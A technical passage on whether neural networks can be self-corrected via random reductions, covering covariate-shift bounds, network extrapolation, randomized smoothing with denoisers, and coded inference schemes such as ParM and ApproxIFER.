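The second property is domination with C = p(n). If an algorithm fails on a set of inputs with probability δ/p(n) under D′, the reduction hits that set with probability at most δ. This is the same calculation that gave us Cε, with D′ as the natural distribution and the outputs of g as the queries. However, Levin's reduction begins with a random x, while a self-corrector must handle every fixed x and gets its randomness from r.

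Levin's theory allows any polynomial factor because the algorithms it considers can reduce their failure probability by running longer. If C is 1,000, the linear corrector needs an error density below 0.025% on natural inputs, and a trained network can't reach that by running longer because its error density is fixed. The biased bits don't meet even Levin's weaker condition, since 1.25ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial.

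Bogdanov and Trevisan also describe how to build a reduction that satisfies the condition. To reduce problems with many different distributions to one problem with nearly uniform inputs, they compress each input x to at most 1 + log₂(1/D(x)) bits. Likely inputs get short codes, and a random string is more likely to begin with a given short code than with a given long one. Each code therefore has probability at least about D(x)/2 under the uniform distribution, apart from a polynomial factor for recording lengths. A self-corrector for a network often has to do the reverse, sending uniform inputs to an algorithm that works on structured ones.

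Under one distribution, a low average error implies correctness on almost every input. This distribution gives a string x a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest description from which a computer can produce x. Suppose an efficient algorithm for a decidable yes-or-no problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution, for every length n. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof that it can err on only finitely many inputs. The first string of length n on which it errs has a short description, "the first error at length n", so for large n its probability exceeds 1/n³, which contradicts the assumption. However, no program can compute K(x), so developers can't use this distribution to train a network.

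### Covariate shift

Learning theorists study this mismatch as *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Liu and colleagues give the example of hospitals whose patients have different demographics, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease. In self-correction, the relation always stays the same because f is a fixed function.

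That assumption alone does not make learning possible. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that receives labeled examples from one distribution and unlabeled examples from the other. A self-corrector could supply the unlabeled examples, since it can generate any number of queries.

Their construction places points at small, equal steps along a line. The training examples are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the learner must predict the labels of the even-numbered points. These could all be 0 or all be 1, and the training data are the same either way. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so it errs at least half the time in one of them. More data of the same kind does not help. The training and test distributions also look similar, since any interval contains nearly the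 same share of the odd points as of the even ones.

A learner can do better with prior information about f. The first bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues allows for any possible set of errors. Their later bounds consider only functions from a chosen class, and replace the total variation distance with the largest change, between the two distributions, in how often two functions from that class disagree. These bounds also add the lowest combined error that any one function in the class has on the two distributions, which is zero if the class contains f.

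The earlier example of f(x) = 7x modulo 101, with digits as the natural inputs, shows how much this can matter. The total variation distance is 91/101, or about 90%. But two different functions of the form ax modulo 101 agree only at x = 0, so they disagree on 90% of the digits and about 99% of all inputs, a difference of only about 9 percentage points. A program of this form that is right on every digit therefore has a query error of at most about 9%. Its query error is actually zero, because a single correct answer at a nonzero digit determines a.

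The earlier program that returned 0 on everything except the digits doesn't have this form. If the class contains both that program and the correct one, the two agree on all digits but disagree on 90% of the queries, so the bound is again useless. A class of large neural networks can contain such pairs for most functions of interest.

Recent theory still relies on assumptions about overlap or the function. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes that every possible target input can also occur in training, and that the density ratio is either bounded or has a finite moment of order above two. Liu and colleagues make the same moment assumption, which they say covers most earlier work. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that source data generally cannot determine the right predictions for an arbitrary target distribution without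 additional structure.

One way to use the overlap is *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each natural training example by its density ratio so that the weighted average estimates the loss on the queries. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes et al., 2010) proves guarantees for this method when the ratio's second moment is bounded, even if the ratio itself is not. By the usual rule of thumb, the effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the second moment. With the 100 biased bits, 10,000 natural examples are equivalent to about 170 uniform ones. Weighting can't help with queries that never occur naturally, because there are no examples to weight.

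*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) addresses the case where the source and target distributions do not overlap. Earlier bounds compare the two distributions' labels at the same input, which is meaningless if the input can occur in only one of them. Chen and Xia instead pair target inputs with source inputs, mostly nearby ones. Their bound depends on how far apart the paired inputs are, how different their labels are, and how fast the network's output can change with its input.

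This works well when the distances are short and the labels change slowly, but a self-corrector's queries usually violate both conditions. A uniformly random 28 by 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 is about 16 units away from a black-and-white scan. Two scans that differ in 100 pixels are only 10 units apart, and a network that distinguishes them must change its output by 1 over that distance. At that rate, its output could change by 1.6 between a scan and a noise image. If error is measured from 0 to 1, this exceeds the largest possible error, so the bound gives no guarantee. For parity functions, even neighboring inputs can have different labels.

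### What the network has learned

One could object that training favors some functions over others. Ordinary training would not add units that make the network miscalculate the permanent whenever a matrix entry exceeds 1, and perhaps it favors functions that remain correct beyond the natural inputs.

Linear regression shows how this objection can be right. Suppose f(x) = w·x with unknown weights w, and a linear model with weights v fits f exactly on its training inputs. Then (v − w)·x = 0 for every training input x. If the training inputs span the space, meaning that every possible input is a weighted sum of them, the equation holds for every x, so v must equal w. The model is then right on every query, however large the density ratio is.

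If the training inputs do not span the space, some nonzero list of weights u satisfies u·x = 0 on all of them. Adding any multiple of u to the model's weights leaves its training predictions unchanged but can change its predictions elsewhere by any amount. Suppose the top left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training scan. The weight on that pixel has no effect on the training error, so gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. If that value is random, a noise image with a bright pixel in that corner will receive a partly random prediction, even though the model is perfect on scans.

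A model's accuracy at the query points depends on whether the training data and training method together determine f. The size of the shift and the test accuracy are not enough to predict it. Two linear models can have perfect accuracy on natural inputs and the same query distribution, yet one can be right on every query while the other is wrong on nearly all of them.

Neural networks need more varied data than linear models do. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It proves that a very wide two-layer network, under idealized training and with enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Training inputs that merely span the space are not enough. In the paper's experiments, the error outside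 the training range was much larger when one input coordinate was constant, as with the black corner pixel, or when some coordinates were restricted to one sign.

For curved functions, even training data in every direction does not ensure accurate extrapolation. Xu and colleagues proved that these networks' predictions approach straight lines far from the origin, and they observed the same behavior just outside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained a ten-unit ReLU network on x² between −1 and 4, with an error of at most 0.27 in that interval. Even if such a network had the correct value of 16 and the correct slope of 8 at x = 4, continuing in a straight line would give 64 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

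Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its internal representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. A self-corrector needs less than this, because it still works if some answers are wrong, and if the right answers are whole numbers, a network can round a slightly inaccurate output to the right one. But the example supports their narrower point that high accuracy within a region doesn't guarantee that a model follows the right rule outside it.

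For real-valued inputs, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a low-degree polynomial model's small squared error can carry over from the training distribution to another, even when the density ratio is infinite, under mild conditions on the distributions. Their experiment also shows that two models trained on the same data can differ greatly outside it. They fitted a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer ReLU network to a product of two sine waves on a small rectangle. On a square 50 times as large, the polynomial remained accurate over a substantial part of the unseen area, while the network failed completely. The theorem does not explain the polynomial's accuracy, since the target is not a polynomial and the bound for degree 20 would include a factor of 50⁴⁰.

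When inputs are Boolean, theorists can sometimes predict which function training will select. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies the lowest-degree polynomial that fits training data from only part of the domain. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, describe conditions under which random feature models, which train only their last layer, converge to this polynomial.

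Suppose bits take the values 1 and −1, the function is the product x₁x₂x₃, and x₁ equals 1 in every natural input. The simpler product x₂x₃ fits the training data perfectly, so a model with an ordinary preference for simple functions learns it instead, even with no adversary involved. The model has perfect test accuracy, but on uniform queries it is wrong whenever x₁ is −1, which is exactly half the time.

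The linear corrector still gives the right answer for every natural x in this case. For products of bits, it multiplies the model's answers at r and at the string whose bits are the products xᵢrᵢ. The model has also learned a product of bits, so the factors that involve r cancel and leave x₂x₃, which is right whenever x₁ is 1. A high query error therefore removes the guarantee but does not always cause failure. Here the corrector only reproduces the answer the model would give for x directly, so it is wrong whenever x₁ is −1.

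Even this prediction depends on how the inputs are encoded. For inputs with more than two possible values, Pushkin and colleagues find that random feature models learn the lowest-degree polynomial if the values are encoded as roots of unity (equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane). With integer encodings, random feature models and transformers may learn a different function.

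## How networks behave on noisy and random inputs

The linear corrector runs a network at x + r and at r alone, and the bounds in the previous section do not determine what a trained network returns on these inputs. Experiments can partly show this, but most add only mild noise to photographs, so x + r is still a recognizable picture. A reduction needs noise strong enough to hide x, and networks behave differently at that strength.

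### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing resembles self-correction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a smoothed one that draws many noise vectors r, runs f on each x + r and returns the most common label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smoothing queries f only on x + r, never on r alone, and it relies on x + r having the same label as x, which makes sense only when the noise is mild.

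The purpose is to protect against adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f returns "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote is still "cat" after any change to x with norm below σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This allows a change of about 16 gray levels out of 255 in each of 100 pixel values.

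The proof considers the worst possible f. Changing x by a vector δ moves the center of the noise by δ. Among all functions that return "cat" for 90% of the original noisy copies, the one whose probability of returning "cat" falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the change, that function returns "cat" with probability Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below 1.28σ.

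As with self-correction, the argument requires no assumptions about how f works. But it guarantees only that the vote is stable, not that it is correct. A network that returned "cat" for every image would have an unlimited radius of protection. A vote over copies near x also cannot fix errors that cluster around x.

### How accuracy falls as the noise grows

The vote can be right only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, natural images and their noisy versions have "virtually disjoint support", so a training set of clean images contains nothing like the queries. They therefore trained each network on images with the same level of noise as its queries.

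Accuracy still fell as σ increased. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of test images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at 1.

Networks trained only on clean images do much worse. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of training and also tried placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a classifier trained on clean images. The table gives the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, all with the same 50-layer architecture. Each row uses the settings that best guaranteed a stable vote within the stated radius, and larger radii generally require stronger noise.

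| Guaranteed radius | Trained on noisy images | Trained on clean images | Trained on clean images, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 12% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 0% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on clean images scored only 10% even at the smallest radius, while the one trained on noise scored 77%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would also score 10%.

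Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible, and adjusted others so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second kind left strange artifacts in the images but led to better guarantees. This approach worked even when they tuned the denoiser on stand-in classifiers and applied it to a different one, so they could put it in front of four commercial image-recognition services whose internals they did not know.

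Better denoisers soon raised these numbers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures. They combined it, without retraining either model, with an existing classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images. Accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60% at 1. These are well above the figures of Cohen and colleagues, although some of the gain comes from a larger classifier trained on more data.

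Carlini and colleagues also trained denoisers on restricted noise levels and tested them on CIFAR-10. With a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25, the classifier was 79% accurate at that level and 16.2% at σ = 0.5. With one trained only at σ = 1, it was 35.5% accurate at that level but 13.9% at σ = 0.25, even though the images there are much clearer. A network can therefore fail on an input that is easier than its training data because the input is unfamiliar. Training on a wide range of noise levels raised accuracy to 85.5%, 72.3% and 44.8% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

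Denoised images can be off-distribution for the classifier. When Carlini and colleagues removed strong noise in many small random steps, the diffusion model added realistic details that changed what the picture showed. A single step gave a blurrier but more faithful image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes a substantial gap between denoised and clean images to errors that build up over several steps. Randomness seems to be part of the problem, because a sampler with 18 deterministic steps beat the single step. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%.

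Later work has extended the method. *DiffSmooth* (2023) smooths the denoised image a second time with local noise and reports better guarantees than eight earlier methods. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion denoising on tasks other than classification, under a range of noise levels and attacks.

### Why mild noise is not enough

Even at σ = 1, the strongest noise in these experiments, the queries depend almost entirely on x. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so its norm is about 194 if they are all near 0.5. By the formula for Gaussian noise given earlier, σ would have to be about 7,700 to bring the distributions of x + r and r within 1% of each other.

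The image remains detectable at σ = 1, even though the noise vector has a norm of about 388, twice that of the image. The noise is spread evenly over 150,528 directions, so along the direction of x it has a standard deviation of only 1, while the image contributes 194. A classifier that combines many pixels can average most of the noise away.

Higher resolution doesn't close the gap between the noise a classifier can tolerate and the noise the reduction needs. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width lets a classifier tolerate twice as much noise, because it can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. But the larger image also has twice the norm, so the reduction needs twice as much noise to hide it.

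The accuracy of smoothed classifiers is therefore evidence about queries near natural images. To predict what happens when the noise hides x, we need to know what networks output on inputs far from their training data.

### Confident answers and straight lines

Classifiers usually score each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as we like.

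The reason is that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a steady rate, and the score with the largest rate pulls ahead without limit. (The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network.)

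Suppose a network has two classes, and the leading class's score exceeds the other's by 0.01 for each unit of the input's distance from the origin. For an image of norm 10, the lead is 0.1 and the softmax confidence is 52%. Gaussian noise with σ = 400 on a 28 by 28 image has a norm of about 11,000, so the lead is 110 and the confidence falls short of 100% by less than 1 part in 10⁴⁷. This confidence is unjustified because it comes only from the size of the noise.

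Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images with bounded pixel values. It therefore covers a corrector that adds Gaussian noise but not one that wraps pixel values around. For bounded images, they propose training the network to give every class equal probability on noise images. They make half of these images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels uniformly at random, and then blur them. Networks trained this way still gave confident answers on nearby images, so Hein and colleagues also search around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and train it to be less confident there.

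*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score outgrows the others far from the data. Both remedies are sensible for ordinary classification, but in a self-corrector they train the network to give all noise the same answer, much like the "no digit" label discussed earlier.

ReLU networks that predict a number also follow straight lines outside their training range. Lines that Xu and colleagues fitted to such predictions explained more than 99% of the variation. They proved that for wide two-layer networks, the slope's deviation from its limit at distance t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Networks with other activation functions could extrapolate some curved functions when the activation resembled the target. For example, tanh networks extrapolated the tanh function if the training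 range was wide enough.

The linear corrector can cancel some of a network's error where the network is linear. If x + r and r lie in the same linear region, the network computes V·u + a at both points, with the same slopes V and constant a. Subtracting the two outputs removes a, so the trial returns V·x. This answer is correct if V gives the right value for x, even if a is far off.

A network's slope can differ between regions. Suppose f(x) = 7x on the real numbers, and a network trained on positive inputs has learned 7·max(0, x), which fits them perfectly. At x = 3, with Gaussian noise r of σ = 400, half of the trials have a positive r and return the correct 21. In nearly all the others, both queries are below zero and the result is 0. The correct answer leads by about 0.3 percentage points, so a vote over any practical number of trials is close to a coin toss. Pixel values are never negative,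 so networks trained on images also have no negative inputs in their training data.

### Drift toward a constant

Other experiments find that networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that predictions drift toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, and for a network trained to minimize squared error, it is the average label.

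They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks, transformers and three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, with scores from 0.5 if the classifier could not do so to 1 if it always could. In all these settings, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant as this score rose.

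Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. In a trained network, the weights of these layers respond strongly to only a few directions. Signals from natural inputs lie along these directions, but signals from unfamiliar inputs largely miss them and shrink from layer to layer, leaving the sum of the network's built-in constants. Training tends to set this sum near the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that the signal can collapse this way if the network is deep and wide enough.

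The way networks behave on noisy inputs can be useful. In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the reward for each possible response to a ten-class problem, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A class chosen blindly earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As noise increased, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often.

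The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images pushed a digit classifier's outputs further from the constant. A network that predicted people's ages from photographs moved toward the constant when the images were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. Its age predictions rose as this noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. This exception matters here because scattered pixel noise is closer than blur to the queries a self-corrector sends. Kang and colleagues did not use pure noise in any of their eight main comparisons.

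These findings are compatible with the theorem about confident answers. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images while keeping pixel values in the normal range, and their theory limits the norm of the input. Hein and colleagues let the norm grow without limit, which eventually magnifies even a weak signal. A corrector that wraps pixel values around is closer to the setting Kang and colleagues studied, while one that adds very large Gaussian noise is closer to that of Hein and colleagues.

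### What a constant answer does to the corrector

Suppose a network predicts the sum of the pixel values in a scan. This function is linear and defined for every image, including noise. The training scans have an average sum of 100. If the network always predicts this average for noise, it returns 100 at both x + r and r, so the trial gives 0. Every other trial also gives 0, so the vote is unanimous but wrong for every scan that isn't completely black.

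A constant answer c defeats other reductions too. Substituting it into the formulas from earlier sections gives the following results.

| Reduction | Result if the network always returns c |
|---|---|
| Linear function, two queries | 0 |
| Product by interpolation, three queries | c |
| Product by splitting both factors, four queries | 4c |
| Sigmoid, two queries | 0.5 (for c other than 0 and 1) |

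None of these results depends on x, but the trials agree perfectly. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be most confident when the network's output did not depend on its input.

Partial drift causes a milder error. If the network moves every prediction nine tenths of the way from the right answer to the average, it returns 0.1f(u) + 90 at each query u. The linear corrector then gives 0.1f(x) instead of f(x). Dividing by 0.1 would fix this only if the drift were equally strong at every query.

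The difference between the two answers is also often 0 when the network is confident. With Gaussian noise of σ = 400 and an image x of norm 10, the directions of the queries x + r and r are only about a twentieth of a degree apart. A network that assigns labels by direction will almost always give both queries the same label.

The labels could also be unrelated to each other. Consider a network that computes sums modulo 10 by choosing among ten classes. Suppose that on the corrector's queries it returns 8 50% of the time, 3 30% of the time and 5 20% of the time, independently at each query. The two labels agree, giving a difference of 0, with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%. The next most common difference is 5, at 30%, so the vote returns 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other difference can be more common than 0, whatever the label frequencies.

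### Why a denoiser cannot rescue a reduction

Denoisers recover much of the accuracy that networks lose under mild noise, but putting one in front of the network doesn't suit a self-corrector, because the reduction needs the value of f at x + r and a denoiser tries to recover x. Even if f(x) would suffice, a denoiser cannot recover x once the noise is strong enough.

If two scans differ by a vector of norm 10 and someone receives a noisy copy of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, the best possible method identifies the original scan with probability Φ(10/(2σ)). At σ = 1 this is over 99.9999%, so the query contains ample information for a good denoiser. The probability falls to 55% at σ = 40 and 50.5% at σ = 400, and with uniform noise modulo 256 it is exactly 50%. No denoiser can do better, whatever its size or training data, because the query doesn't contain enough information.

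A denoiser trained to minimize squared error ideally returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the query. When the query is independent of x, this average is the same blurry image every time, the mean of the training images. The classifier then always gives the same answer, and the linear corrector returns 0. A denoiser that generates realistic images would instead produce a scan of some random digit. The classifier might label that scan correctly, but the label would be unrelated to x.

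The corrector has r, so it can subtract r from x + r and recover x exactly. But the network would then run on x, where it may always be wrong. Averaging many queries has the same drawback. Averaging 160,000 copies of x with independent noise of σ = 400 reduces the noise to σ = 1, but the result is a recognizable picture of x.

It would be a bad sign for the reduction if a denoiser could reliably recover x from a single query, because queries for different inputs would have clearly different distributions and the network's error rate could again depend on x.

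## How networks behave on linear combinations of inputs

The linear corrector computes f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r), where r is noise. Engineers who run neural networks on many servers use the same formula, with a second real image in place of r, to save time rather than correct mistakes. Their experiments are the closest practical test of what networks do with sums of inputs.

A company that offers a network to the public keeps copies of it on many servers, and at any moment a few are slow. Sending every image to two servers would hide most delays but double the computation. *Coded inference* makes three queries for every two images instead of four. One server receives the image X₁, another receives X₂, and a third receives their pixel-by-pixel sum, X₁ + X₂. If the first server is late, the system estimates its answer as f(X₁ + X₂) − f(X₂), where f is the network. The third server's input is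 a *coded query*, a weighted sum of real inputs that a network receives in place of the inputs themselves.

In self-correction, f is the function we want to compute. The identity holds exactly for f, but the network may deviate from f. In coded inference, f is the network itself, so its answer to a coded query is right by definition, and the error arises because a nonlinear network doesn't satisfy the identity. A perfect scheme would reproduce f(X₁), including any mistake the network makes on X₁.

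### Training a separate network on sums

*Parity Models* (Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman, 2019) illustrates the problem with two functions of a single number. If f(X) = 2X, subtracting f(X₂) from f(X₁ + X₂) gives f(X₁). If f(X) = X², squaring the sum adds a cross term 2X₁X₂, so the inputs 3 and 4 give f(7) − f(4) = 33 instead of f(3) = 9. A classifier that outputs probabilities can't satisfy f(X₁ + X₂) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) for any pair of images, because the entries of f(X₁ + X₂) add up to 1 and those of f(X₁) + f(X₂) add up to 2.

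Their system, ParM, keeps the addition and subtraction but puts a different network, the *parity model*, on the third server. The parity model has the same architecture as the deployed network, so it takes the same time to run. They train it on sums of two images from the deployed network's training set, so it trains on the kind of query it will receive, which is also why Blum's plan worked. They label each sum with f(X₁) + f(X₂), using the deployed network's outputs. For a cat and a dog, the label is close to 1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. They can also use the sum of the true labels.

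The deployed network for CIFAR-10 was about 93% accurate, and answers reconstructed from sums of two images were 87.4% accurate. Across all the image and speech classification tasks, reconstruction from pairs lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points. Reconstruction worked less well for drawing a box around a bird in a photograph, where the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) fell from 0.945 to 0.674.

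Accuracy drops quickly as more images go into each sum. If a tenth of the answers are late, ParM's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 0.4, 1.9 and 4.1 points for sums of two, three and four images. Only the late tenth needs reconstruction, so the reconstructed answers must be about 19 points worse than the originals for three images and 41 points worse for four. Shrinking the images and placing them side by side, instead of adding them, gave 89% accuracy for two images and 74% for four. On ImageNet, this version's top-five accuracy was 61% for pairs.

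ParM assigns labels to pairs of images, and two pairs with the same sum can need different labels. Suppose each input is two bits, and f is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Then (0,0) + (1,1) and (0,1) + (1,0) both equal (1,1), but the correct label is 0 for the first sum and 2 for the second. This rarely happens with photographs, because they fill so little of the space of possible images that the sum of two usually determines which two were added.

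But the sum doesn't determine the order of the images. To recover both answers when both are late, Kosaian and colleagues propose a second parity model that maps the same sum to f(X₁) + 2f(X₂). Swapping the images changes this target but not the sum. If the order is random, a model can do no better than predict the average of the two targets, 1.5(f(X₁) + f(X₂)), which adds no information to the first parity model's answer.

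### Querying the unmodified network

ParM's predecessor, *Learning a Code* (2018), kept the deployed network on every server and trained an encoder and decoder to work with it. According to Kosaian and colleagues, the method reconstructed CIFAR-10 answers with up to 82% accuracy, but encoding and decoding took up to seven times as long as running the network.

*ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) also uses the unmodified network but trains nothing. It assigns each image a position on a number line and draws a curve through the images, so that every position corresponds to a blend of them. The servers receive blends from other positions. Their answers lie on a second curve, in output space, which the decoder interpolates to estimate the answers at the original positions. *ApproxIFER* takes its interpolation formula from *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing* (2020), which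 used it to train networks on blended images with blended labels. The formula is a ratio of polynomials, because ordinary polynomial interpolation is numerically unstable.

With two images and one spare server, X₀ is at position 0.707, X₁ is at −0.707, and the queries to the three servers are the blends at positions 1, 0 and −1. The curve through the two images is a straight line, and the weight of X₀ at position z is (z + 0.707)/1.414. The last column of the table assumes the images are 10 units apart, like the pair of digit scans in an earlier example.

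| Server | Weight on X₀ | Weight on X₁ | Distance to the nearer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.21 | −0.21 | 2.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Third | −0.21 | 1.21 | 2.1 |

Two of the three queries are each mostly one image with exaggerated contrast, plus a faint negative of the other. Even the equal blend is only 5 units from a real scan, compared with about 16 for uniform noise. The weights add up to 1, so probabilities can satisfy the identity, which they could not do with ParM's sums.

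If the second server is late, the remaining two answers are enough to label both images, provided the network ignores the faint negatives. If the first server is late, the decoder has to extrapolate:

f(X₀) ≈ 1.71 f(equal blend) − 0.71 f(mostly X₁).

Suppose X₀ is a cat, X₁ is a dog, and the network assigns probability 1 to "dog" for the third server's image. If it assigns the equal blend probability p of being a cat and 1 − p of being a dog, the estimate for X₀ is 1.71p for "cat" and 1 − 1.71p for "dog". The decoder therefore labels X₀ correctly if p is above 29%. If the network classifies the blend as a frog, the decoder labels the cat a frog. The result depends on the network's output for the one query that doesn't resemble either image, and the decoder multiplies any error in that output by 1.71.

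Larger groups of images produce fewer easy queries. With eight images and one spare server, the same formulas give nine queries, and only the first and last consist mostly of one image. In the middle query, two images have a weight of 0.73 each, and the other six have weights with magnitudes between 0.15 and 0.26, some of them negative.

Soleymani and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one late server. Compared with running the network directly, accuracy fell by 14 points for VGG-16, 12 for ResNet-34, 14 for ResNet-50, 13 for DenseNet-161 and 16 for GoogLeNet. (They give the group size as 12 in one place and 8 in another.) ResNet-18 lost less, at most 4.4 points in groups of eight with two or three late servers. These figures combine the network's behavior on blends with the decoder's amplification, so we can't infer from them how often the network's output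 on a single blend is wrong.

ApproxIFER also beat ParM on larger groups, where ParM's sums become hard to decipher:

| Group size | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 points | 7 points | 51 points |
| 12 | 36 points | 17 points | 58 points |

A likely reason for this gap is that ApproxIFER's blends usually give one or two images most of the weight, while a sum of twelve images weights them all equally. Training on the queries can't explain the gap, because ParM's third network was trained on its queries and ApproxIFER's network was not.

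### Wrong answers from servers

ApproxIFER can also handle servers that return false answers. It locates them with a version of the Reed–Solomon decoding described earlier, which looks for a curve that fits most of the answers. It needs 28 servers to process 12 images when two servers are faulty, whereas sending each image to five servers and taking a majority vote would need 60. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 5 points for the same five architectures. This was a smaller drop than with one late server and no false answers, probably because the decoder had more than two answers per image.

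The faulty servers in these experiments added independent Gaussian noise to their answers, so the results don't show self-correction of the network's own mistakes. Those mistakes are present on every server. If the network misclassifies X₀ as a dog, and does the same for every blend that is mostly X₀, its answers still fit a smooth curve, so the decoder detects no error and returns "dog".

The theorem behind the error locator assumes that a ratio of polynomials of limited degree fits the correct answers exactly. A network's answers only approximate such a ratio, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

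### Error bounds from smoothness

Later theory bounds the reconstruction error for arbitrary smooth functions. The scheme in *Coded Computing for Resilient Distributed Computing* (2024), now known as general coded computing, replaces both curves with smoothing splines, which pass close to given points while bending as little as possible. Let u be the encoder's curve, αₖ the position of the k-th of K inputs, N the number of servers and S the largest number that may be late. For functions of one variable and suitably spaced positions, the mean squared error is at most

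C((S + 1)/N)³ ∫ |(f ∘ u)″|² + (2q²/K) Σ (u(αₖ) − xₖ)².

Here C is a constant, f ∘ u is the network's output along the curve, and q is the most the output can change per unit of input. The first term measures how sharply the network's output bends between the original inputs, and the second measures how far the curve misses those inputs. With one late server, going from 20 to 40 servers divides the first term by 8.

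*Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) extends the bound to functions of many variables, assuming that the function's slope and curvature are bounded at every possible input. A ReLU network has kinks where its linear regions meet, so it doesn't satisfy this assumption exactly.

If each server is late independently with probability p, the number of late servers grows in proportion to N, and the bound above no longer shrinks. Moradi and Maddah-Ali prove in *General Coded Computing in a Probabilistic Straggler Regime* (2025) that the error still goes to zero, at a rate of log³(N)/N³ for splines and log⁴(N)/N² for Berrut's formula. Only the longest run of neighboring late servers matters, because it leaves the widest gap in the curve. With 1,000 servers and p = 0.1, about 100 are late, but the longest run is typically about three.

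False answers are also tolerable if they are bounded and few. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) obtains an error of order (E/N)^(6/5) when E of the N servers are malicious. This doesn't require identifying the malicious servers, because a stiff enough spline limits how far a false value can shift the curve.

All these rates are for fixed inputs and a growing number of servers. The queries then get closer together along one curve, and some approach the original images. As with randomized smoothing, the bounds hold whether or not the network is accurate.

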